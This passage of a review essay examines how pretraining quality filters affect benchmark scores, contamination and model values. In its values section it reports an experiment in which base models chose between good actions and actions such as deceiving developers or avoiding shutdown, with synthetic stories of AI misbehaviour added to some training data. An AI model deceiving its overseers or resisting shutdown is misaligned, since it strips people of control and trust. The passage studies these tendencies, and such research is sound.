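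To test this account, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into tenths by quality score. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss kept falling on the top tenth but rose sharply on the bottom tenth. Further training on the top tenth improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy score, while training on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

### Imitating the reference corpus directly

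A developer who wants text like the reference corpus can use importance sampling, which draws pages from the pool in the proportions found in that corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted the pool into clusters of similar pages and sampled each cluster as often as it occurs in the reference corpus. They needed 4,096 clusters for OpenOrca and 260,000 for ARC-Easy.

Models trained on these samples predicted the reference corpus better than models trained on filtered text. They also scored higher on the ARC-Easy test when the reference corpus was the ARC-Easy questions, but the models trained on filtered text had higher test scores when it was OpenOrca.

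PU theory offers one explanation. Under SCAR, a page with likelihood ratio r is good with probability πr. If 10% of the pool in the example is good, all the worked answers are good, as are half the explanations and 13% of the conversations. Importance sampling would produce the same mixture of kinds as the reference corpus, but only 45% of the sampled pages would be good, because it replaces the reference corpus's good conversations with ordinary ones from the pool, most of which are bad. Of the pages that pass the 10% filter, 60% are good.

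The filter's advantage depends on how strict it is, since at a keep rate of 40% only 25% of the pages it keeps would be good. The advantage does not depend on π, because a lower π reduces all these percentages by the same factor. However, the strict filter discards every good conversation.

Nait Saada and colleagues explain this slightly differently, arguing that reference documents resembling the pool are probably of lower quality themselves. The PU explanation works even if every reference document is good. Both explanations treat the likelihood ratio as a sign of quality, but if SCAR fails, a high ratio may instead reflect the reference corpus's style or subject matter. Test scores could then rise only because the pages the filter scores highest are closer to school science.

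### Filtering a second time

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether a reference corpus large enough to train on would be better training data than the documents selected with it. They built such a corpus by training a classifier with OpenOrca as the reference and keeping the top 20% of the pool. They then trained a second classifier with that 20% as the reference and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the top 1% reached an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the top 20%.

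They conclude that filtering can produce better training text than the reference corpus, even when reference text is plentiful. But their large reference corpus was itself filtered web text, so the experiment does not show that filtered pages are better than curated text such as OpenOrca.

It is also unclear how much the second classifier added. Every page in the top 20% is five times as common in the new reference corpus as in the pool, so an ideal classifier using the same features would give all these pages the same score. A logistic regression cannot fit the sharp step at the 20% cutoff, and would probably rank the pages above it in much the same order as the first classifier did. If so, the experiment mainly compares keep rates of 1% and 20%, and stricter filtering had already raised accuracy in the earlier tests. Training a third model on the first classifier's top 1% would help settle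 this.

### Data-conditioning

If filtered text is not closer to the reference corpus, it might still be better in some more general sense. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test for this, which they call *data-conditioning*. One dataset is better conditioned than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second itself, with the same amount of training:

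loss on B after training on A ≤ loss on B after training on B

If training were perfect, a model trained on filtered text could not beat a model trained on unfiltered text at predicting unfiltered text. Real training is imperfect, and a model may learn faster from clean text, so the model trained on filtered text could still do better.

The researchers first tried the test on text they had damaged themselves by shuffling the tokens in some of the documents. They trained models on sets with different shares of shuffled documents. Models trained on less damaged sets mostly predicted the more damaged sets better than models trained on the more damaged sets did. Models trained on no shuffled documents were the exception, presumably because they had not learned to predict shuffled text. The pattern held for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but narrowed with longer training.

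The filter based on OpenOrca showed no such pattern. When the researchers divided the pool into separate bands by score, models trained on pages from the middle bands predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those bands. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may contain more varied text.

The filter probably fails because its score measures how closely text resembles instructions with answers. Learning to predict such text gives a model limited help with forum posts or product pages, even when the answers are clear. In the shuffling test, by contrast, all the sets covered the same topics and styles and differed only in how damaged the text was.

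The failure is good evidence that the score does not measure cleanliness in general. It doesn't show that the selected pages are bad or useless. Excellent chemistry textbooks would probably fail the same test against a set of recipes, but a developer might still want the textbooks.

Nait Saada and colleagues advise developers to use filters to remove bad text on a large scale rather than to pick out a tiny set of the best pages. The loss and data-conditioning results support this advice better than the ARC-Easy scores, which mostly continued to improve at the strictest keep rates.

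### Benchmark questions in the filtered text

Some of the benchmark gains may come from leaked test questions. *Gaperon*, a report on a family of open French and English models, describes an experiment on whether quality filters favour such questions. The team made 35 short documents, each containing a benchmark question and its solution. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (difficult science questions). They mixed these with 99,965 pages from FineWeb and ranked everything with four classifiers.

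DCLM's classifier placed all 25 documents from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank benchmark questions highly, though less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier did not noticeably favour them. It was trained on a language model's ratings of pages for general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar.

If a filter keeps only the top 5% of pages and one of them contains a leaked question, the question will appear about 20 times as often when a model is trained on a fixed number of tokens. The experiment may overstate the effect on real pages, where leaked questions often appear among menus and advertisements that could lower the page's score.

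The Gaperon team also found 24% of MMLU questions in the training data for OLMo 2, which includes text selected by DCLM's classifier, and 1% in the data for OLMo 1, which used a different filter. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, reports that DCLM's filtered dataset contained 27.7% of MMLU questions and about 32% of ARC questions. An unfiltered crawl from January 2025 contained fewer questions from most benchmarks, but the DCLM dataset is larger and covers many more years, so the filter may not be the main reason for the difference.

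It is harder to tell how much these leaks raise scores. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the others. But Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also did better on the same questions, by 5.4 and 8.4 points. These models may have seen the same web pages, or the questions may be easier. In DCLM's own check, removing text that overlapped with MMLU did not lower the score.

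*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models on original and paraphrased test questions. It finds that contamination raises scores but seldom changes which model ranks higher. The ranking result may not hold for tests of filters, because public models may have similar exposure to leaked questions, whereas a filtering experiment may compare a model with high exposure to one with much less.

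Gaperon's models scored poorly on benchmarks, but a language model used as a judge tended to prefer their writing to that of comparable models. This suggests selecting for good writing and selecting for test scores can have different results. The filter may not explain the poor scores, though. In an earlier comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models, the text that Gaperon's classifier ranked in the top 10% and text from FineWeb-Edu gave the strongest results on five benchmarks. Gaperon lists other possible causes, including the training code and the timing of changes to the data mixture.

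### Larger models and looser filters

The best keep rate may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this with a filter that ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark tasks. The paper compares keep rates of 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% over a wide range of training compute.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best keep rate tested |
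|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ | 3% |
| Around 10²² | 10% |
| Above 10²³ | 30% |

The paper estimates that the best keep rate grows with the fourth root of compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should keep about 1.8 times as much text. Because the models were trained on each page only once, a shortage of text cannot explain the trend. The paper suggests that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar trend with ordinary quality filters and found none distinguishable from noise. They think the other paper's reliance on extrapolation probably explains the disagreement.

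When Reflection prepared the data for Beam, it found that larger models did best with looser filters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company divided its English web text into 20 tiers by quality score and trained models of increasing size on the best few tiers. It reduced the supply of text for the smaller models so that they would repeat pages about as often as the full-sized model. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers, or 15% of the text, and the largest with the top six, or 30%. Reflection kept nine tiers for Beam because the final training run was much longer than any of these tests.

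A good ranking still helped at this scale. With the same schedule for repeating pages, training on data ranked by DCLM's classifier took on average about 1.35 times as much compute to reach the same loss on general web text as training on data ranked by Reflection's own classifier. Repeating the better tiers more often, rather than sampling all the retained tiers equally, reduced the compute needed by roughly another 10%.

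Developers of other recent datasets have also moved away from a single strict cutoff. *Olmo 3* describes discarding the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeating the best pages up to seven times. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) recovers useful training text from pages that ordinary filters rank low. In its experiments, as in Gao's study, the best amount of filtering depended on the task. Strict filters worked best for reasoning and coding, while looser ones preserved a wider range of factual knowledge.

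### Training without a filter

Mohri and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which a developer has limited text but as much compute as the model can use. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl containing 670 million to 10 billion tokens. The experiments took more than 20,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. The table shows the five filters they applied to the smallest sample.

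| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Requires some common English words | 50.4% |
| Limits repetition | 45.3% |
| Keeps English pages | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but eventually gave the best results for the larger models. The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic educational texts, so the models trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss even on the kinds of text that filters tend to favour. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but roughly followed the same trend.

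The DCLM version contained only about 14 million tokens, and might have given worse results only because the models had to train on the same tokens so many times. To check this, Mohri and colleagues increased it to 100 million tokens. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

They also added deliberate junk to the unfiltered sample. Extra web pages with the words in random order made the 15-million-parameter model worse. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with these pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the originals eight to one, and even then its loss was still falling when training ended. Shuffled pages still contain some information, since "Paris" and "France" may appear in the same document. Random strings of letters generally did not help, but they did less harm to larger models.

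The researchers suggest that a large model can store patterns from junk separately from useful ones, while in a small model they compete for space. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks with unrelated inputs. Its lowest possible error is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + noise

Here r is the number of independent patterns the model can hold, and the σ values are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. The model loses accuracy only on the patterns it cannot hold. Once it can hold all of them, junk tasks no longer interfere with useful ones. Language models are far more complicated, so the proof illustrates the idea but does not show that it holds for them.

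### How much compute would be enough

The larger the sample of unfiltered text, the more passes through it a model needs before it outperforms one trained on the RefinedWeb version. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. Larger models needed fewer passes.

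From these results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's raw pool would start to outperform filtering at around 10³⁰ FLOPs. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. One of their two estimates assumes four passes through the text. With four passes, 10³⁰ FLOPs would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters, using the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Beam has about half a trillion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token.

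This forecast extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the researchers tested. It also compares the raw pool only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, so it does not predict when a quality classifier would stop being useful on text that those rules have already cleaned.

### Where the results conflict

Most experiments in which filtering helps use a pool of text far larger than the model can train on with the available compute. Nait Saada and colleagues, for instance, trained on 8 billion tokens from a pool of 32 trillion. Under these conditions, every junk page takes the place of a better one. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, large models could train on the whole sample many times, so filtering only reduced the text available to them. At low compute, they also found that filtering helps, and they expect it to remain important whenever compute is scarce.

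These results conflict with the belief that low-quality text is harmful in itself. They also suggest that a keep rate chosen with small models may not suit much larger ones.

Beam falls between these two situations. Reflection trained it on 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text drawn from 5.5 trillion distinct ones, an average of about 1.5 passes. Reflection's classifier had removed another 8.2 trillion tokens that it could have used instead of repeating text. Its tests therefore favoured repeating the better pages over adding the worst ones, even though the best keep rate was rising with scale.

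Mohri and colleagues expect one kind of text to cause harm regardless of a model's size, which is false text that looks just like accurate text. A model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the wrong answer. Suppose a share q of the relevant statements is correct, and the filter passes false statements at ρ times the rate of correct ones. After filtering, the correct share is

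q / (q + (1 − q)ρ)

The filter helps only if it passes false statements less often than correct ones (ρ < 1). If 60% of the statements are correct and the filter passes false ones half as often as correct ones, the correct share rises to 75%. The share stays at 60% if the filter passes both equally often, no matter how many pages it removes.

To see how common false statements are, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from four MMLU subjects and had GPT-5 mini classify them. On average, they found 2.0 to 5.9 pages per question that supported the correct answer and at most 0.23 that contradicted it. This was a small check on textbook subjects, and the ratio of correct to false statements may be worse for contested topics such as health or politics. A filter based on resemblance may do little to improve that ratio, since the reconstructed GPT-3 filter gave similar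 scores to reliable and unreliable news.

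## What filtering does to model values

The pages a filter keeps could affect the opinions in a model's answers as well as its test scores. Researchers measure a model's "values" by how it answers opinion surveys, which political statements it agrees with, how it describes speakers of different dialects, and how often it produces toxic text. These measures describe behaviour and do not require a model to hold beliefs as a person does.

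Survey questions about a model's values can also pick up accidents of wording. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. On average, a model gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 tries for 53% of the choices. When they asked for the same choices in everyday settings, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, only about a quarter of the preferences remained. A model's answer to one survey question in one wording is therefore weak evidence of a value.

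The argument that filters shape values has three premises. Filters change whose views are in the training data. That data affects how a *base model*, a model fresh from pretraining, tends to answer. And the effect survives *post-training*, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Each premise has some evidence, but from separate studies of different models.

### Views in the filtered data

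Filters remove more of some groups' writing than of others', which makes the first premise plausible. But members of a group disagree with each other, and a page about plumbing may express no opinion, so testing the premise requires counting the views themselves.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this for four pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, since revised). They randomly sampled English documents, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most neutral documents had no political content.

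| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Pile* | Pretraining (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining (Olmo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining (Olmo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolci SFT | Example answers (Olmo 3) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
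| Dolci DPO | Preferred and rejected answers (Olmo 3) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the ratio is highest in the post-training data. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

For eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, the researchers also counted the documents for and against a position and calculated

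stance = (for − against) / (for + against)

All six datasets leaned the same way on every issue, and the stances of the four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that differences in curation may have little effect on the overall politics of a corpus. But *The Pile* and RefinedWeb, which they describe as the least curated, differed significantly from both Olmo 3 corpora in the strength of their stances on foreign and economic policy.

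This is evidence that filtering does not have a large effect on the broad balance of left and right. It can't isolate the effect of any one filter, because the corpora also differ in their sources, dates and cleaning rules, and none of them is an unfiltered crawl. The corpora would also agree if all the developers' filters had shifted the balance in the same direction.

A more direct test would label documents before filtering and record how many of each kind survive:

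ratio after = ratio before × (share of left-leaning documents kept / share of right-leaning documents kept)

If a filter kept 12% of left-leaning documents and 8% of right-leaning ones, a left-to-right ratio of 1.8 would rise to 2.7. Anyone with an open filter and a sample of the pool could run this test, because it requires no model training. It would still miss some changes in whose views are present. For example, a farmer and a professor may both support free childcare, but for different reasons and in different words. A filter that discarded the farmer's page and kept the professor's would barely change the count of supporters.

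### From the data to the base model

Ceron and colleagues next compared the models' political stances with those in the training data. They gave each model 239 political statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They used 72 versions of each statement to reduce the influence of wording, and sampled 30 answers to each version. Across the eight issues, the Olmo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in Dolma 3 and 0.91 with those in Dolmino 3. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and its corpus. For Pythia and *The Pile*, it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

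We would expect high correlations if models absorb the politics of their training data. But each correlation rests on only eight points, and the corpora are too similar to show that a model follows its own corpus more closely than another. If a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with a second, the model's stances must correlate with the second at 0.71 or more, even if its developers never used the second corpus. The researchers also point out that a correlation does not show that changing the data would change the model.

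The evidence that models pick up something from their particular corpus is clearer. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter network to tell which dataset a text came from. They used seven datasets, all derived from Common Crawl. For C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, whose developers used similar cleaning steps, the network was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached about 87%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task.

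One pair of datasets comes close to isolating a quality filter. The network told FineWeb from its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, 78% of the time.

Mansour and Heckel then generated text with three base models, one trained on RefinedWeb, one on DCLM's filtered data and one on FineWeb-Edu, starting each text from a single token. A network trained only on the original datasets matched 89.2% of the generated texts to the dataset their model was trained on, close to its 89.8% accuracy on real text from those datasets. Differences between filtered datasets therefore carry over into the text models generate.

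These differences are traces of the training corpus and may have nothing to do with values. For example, DCLM's text extractor often puts a blank line between sentences, which helps make its data easy to recognise, but learning this habit doesn't give a model an opinion on an issue such as migration. When the researchers stripped the formatting from C4 and FineWeb, classification accuracy fell from 87% to 72%, and a simple classifier that used only word counts reached 63%. The remaining clues include vocabulary and subject matter. A model that often writes about energy could be for or against nuclear power, so even a trace of subject matter doesn't show which position a model takes.

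A filter that leaves only a faint trace could still change a model's values. Political documents make up only about 5% of the pretraining corpora, so a filter could reverse their balance and leave most pages looking the same. Mansour and Heckel originally called these traces "biases" but changed the term to "fingerprints" so that readers would not confuse them with social prejudice.

To show that data change a model's dispositions, researchers have to alter the data and train again. Ceron and colleagues cite several papers, including one by Feng and others (2023), in which researchers slightly shifted models' political leaning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on a different disposition. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM, and varied only the text about AI. For one version, they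 removed documents that a blocklist had flagged for discussing AI or for portraying intelligent machines as evil, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to keep the amount of text the same. For two further versions, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly.

The test described situations in which an AI system could, for instance, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and offered two actions for each. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action, which random guessing would select half the time. The second column covers situations for which the researchers had written no synthetic documents.

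| Training data | Situations in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing less than a tenth of the pretraining documents changed the answers by 14 to 18 percentage points. This is the closest existing experiment to a test of quality filters, and it supports the second premise. However, the blocklist targeted the subject of the test, while a quality filter removes text on all subjects, so its effect on any one opinion could be much smaller. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

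### What survives post-training

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns from example answers, followed by *preference training*, in which it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same two stages, using 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons. A large difference remained when they then tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on stories of good behaviour chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

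Before post-training, the model trained on the bad stories chose the bad action more often than the unfiltered model did, but after post-training it did so less often. The researchers suggest that post-training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model has already learned to represent.

The same may be true of toxic text. Developers have commonly removed it from pretraining data, and Tice and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Longpre and others as one example. They also cite work from 2025 in which including some toxic text in pretraining led to safer finished models. If that holds generally, a filter that makes a base model less toxic could make the finished model harder to correct, and testing only the base model for toxicity would be misleading.

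Vo and colleagues tracked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training stages. Strong preferences that survived rewording rose only slightly, from 9.8% of choices in the base model to 12.6% at the end of training, while preferences that did not survive rewording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. After supervised fine-tuning, the most robust preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least robust. Pretraining therefore seems to set many of the lasting preferences, at least for choices about butterflies and similar topics. This may not hold for moral and political opinions, because developers deliberately train models on how to answer questions about them.

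The researchers also report that robust preferences are harder to remove. Further fine-tuning for variety reduced the share of robust preferences by 4.5 percentage points and the share of other preferences by 10.3 points. But robust preferences were rarer to begin with. If the starting shares were 10.8% and 25.0%, as they were for the fine-tuned model in the full test, both fell by about two fifths.

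Pretraining can also affect *reward models*, which are language models that developers retrain to score answers. These scores then guide the assistant's post-training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same difference.

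Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a gap remained between Qwen, a Chinese model, and each of the other two. Identical post-training therefore does not always erase differences between base models, but these results do not show that filters caused the differences, because Llama and Gemma differ in far more than how their developers selected web pages.

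Other experiments suggest a larger role for post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during post-training and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, in a direction that depended on the training examples. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

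Bhatia and colleagues found that later preference training usually changed models' values little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. Their figures include some sizeable exceptions, such as one method that raised support on climate change by 27 points.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training can undo a preference. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the US give different answers. From these they made 11 training sets, with the share of Democratic answers ranging from 0% to 100%, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama on each. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set made all 11 models agree equally with the two parties. Preference training on a balanced set changed them little, and a strongly partisan model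 needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. With some sequences of methods, no mixture of answers made the model balanced.

Liu and colleagues created these preferences through fine-tuning, and preferences learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining may be harder to remove. Still, their results and those of Bhatia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite a base model's opinions on the subjects that the fine-tuning examples cover. More of the base model's tendencies probably remain on other subjects.

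This also complicates the evidence from Olmo 3, whose political stances pointed the same way before and after post-training. The stances may have persisted from pretraining, but post-training could also have produced them again, because the post-training data lean further left than the pretraining data.

### Dialect prejudice

A model's attitudes to dialect are plausibly one tendency that post-training doesn't change. Developers train models not to insult racial groups, but probably few of their examples concern how a model judges someone who writes "he be driving". Researchers measure these attitudes by giving a model the same message in two dialects and comparing the traits it associates with the writer.

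In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama 3 8B before and after three kinds of preference training, and on Mistral before and after one of them. The associations with African American English changed little in either model, while attitudes to racial groups named in the prompt changed more easily. Supervised fine-tuning before preference training made the associations even harder to shift. The researchers also translated the preference data into African American English to see whether more exposure to the dialect would help, but the overall pattern remained.

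The original Llama 3 associated African American English with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones.

More recent models show the prejudice too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three post-trained models, including DeepSeek-V3, by having them rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the versions in African American English as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap widened when they saw both versions together, which matters for uses such as ranking job applicants. Further fine-tuning to score both versions equally reduced the gap for some traits when a model rated the tweets separately, but did not reduce it consistently when the model compared them.

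*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, the models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. The effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.12 standard deviations, and only modestly larger than those from a meaningless comparison between people who like red and people who like blue. For some pairs of opposites, both words became more likely. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, made the models more likely to describe a roommate as "loud" and also as "quiet", which looks more like confusion than a stereotype.

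In their results, the two varieties that were hardest for the models to predict were also the ones the models associated with the most negative words, and the correlation between difficulty and negativity was 0.92. In the experiment by Penedo and colleagues, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb made African American tweets much harder to predict. A filter that removes a dialect could therefore increase a model's prejudice against its speakers. But the correlation comes from just four varieties of English, and no study has tested whether making a dialect harder to predict makes a model's judgements harsher.

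Filtering could also reduce prejudice. Some of the text that filters remove mocks or imitates African American Language, and a model trained without it might repeat fewer stereotypes. Post-training may add prejudice too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored standard English higher than African American Language. None of these studies varied the filter, so they cannot show that filtering caused the prejudice they measured.

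### A decisive experiment

A limited literature search found no experiment that varies only the quality filter and then measures a model's values. Such an experiment would start with one lightly cleaned pool and make several selections of the same size:

- random pages, with no quality filter
- pages that a classifier trained on Wikipedia ranks highest
- pages that a classifier trained on instructions and answers ranks highest
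- pages that a language model's ratings mark as educational
- random pages with the same mixture of topics and formats as one of the filtered selections

The last selection would separate the effect of choosing certain subjects from the effect of choosing certain pages within a subject. All five selections would use the same text extractor, so that blank lines and leftover menus could not distinguish them. Every model would train on the same number of tokens without repeating any.

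Before training, the researchers would measure the political stances and dialects in each selection to test the first premise. They would then train base models and give each one the same surveys, political statements, dialect comparisons and toxicity tests, with every question worded in many ways. Base models follow instructions poorly, so it would be better to compare the probabilities they assign to fixed answers than to ask for their opinions. A few meaningless questions, like the one about red and blue, would show how large a difference the method produces by accident.

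Each selection would need several training runs with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of documents, because researchers could not tell a real effect from chance with a single run per filter. Suppose the share of liberal answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between two filters would then have a margin of error of about 4.5 points with three runs per filter, and about 3 points with five.

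Finally, every model would go through identical post-training and then the same tests again. It would help to do this twice, once with ordinary data and once with all opinionated examples removed. If the differences between filters disappeared only with the ordinary data, the opinionated examples probably overwrote them. If they disappeared both times, even neutral post-training would be enough to erase them.

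The main obstacle is computing time. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, so 25 runs of that size would take half a million hours. Billion-parameter models like the Ultra-FineWeb team's take about 1,200 GPU hours each, which would bring the total down to 30,000. But models that small may answer many survey questions almost at random, in which case finding no difference between the filters would be weak evidence that none exists.
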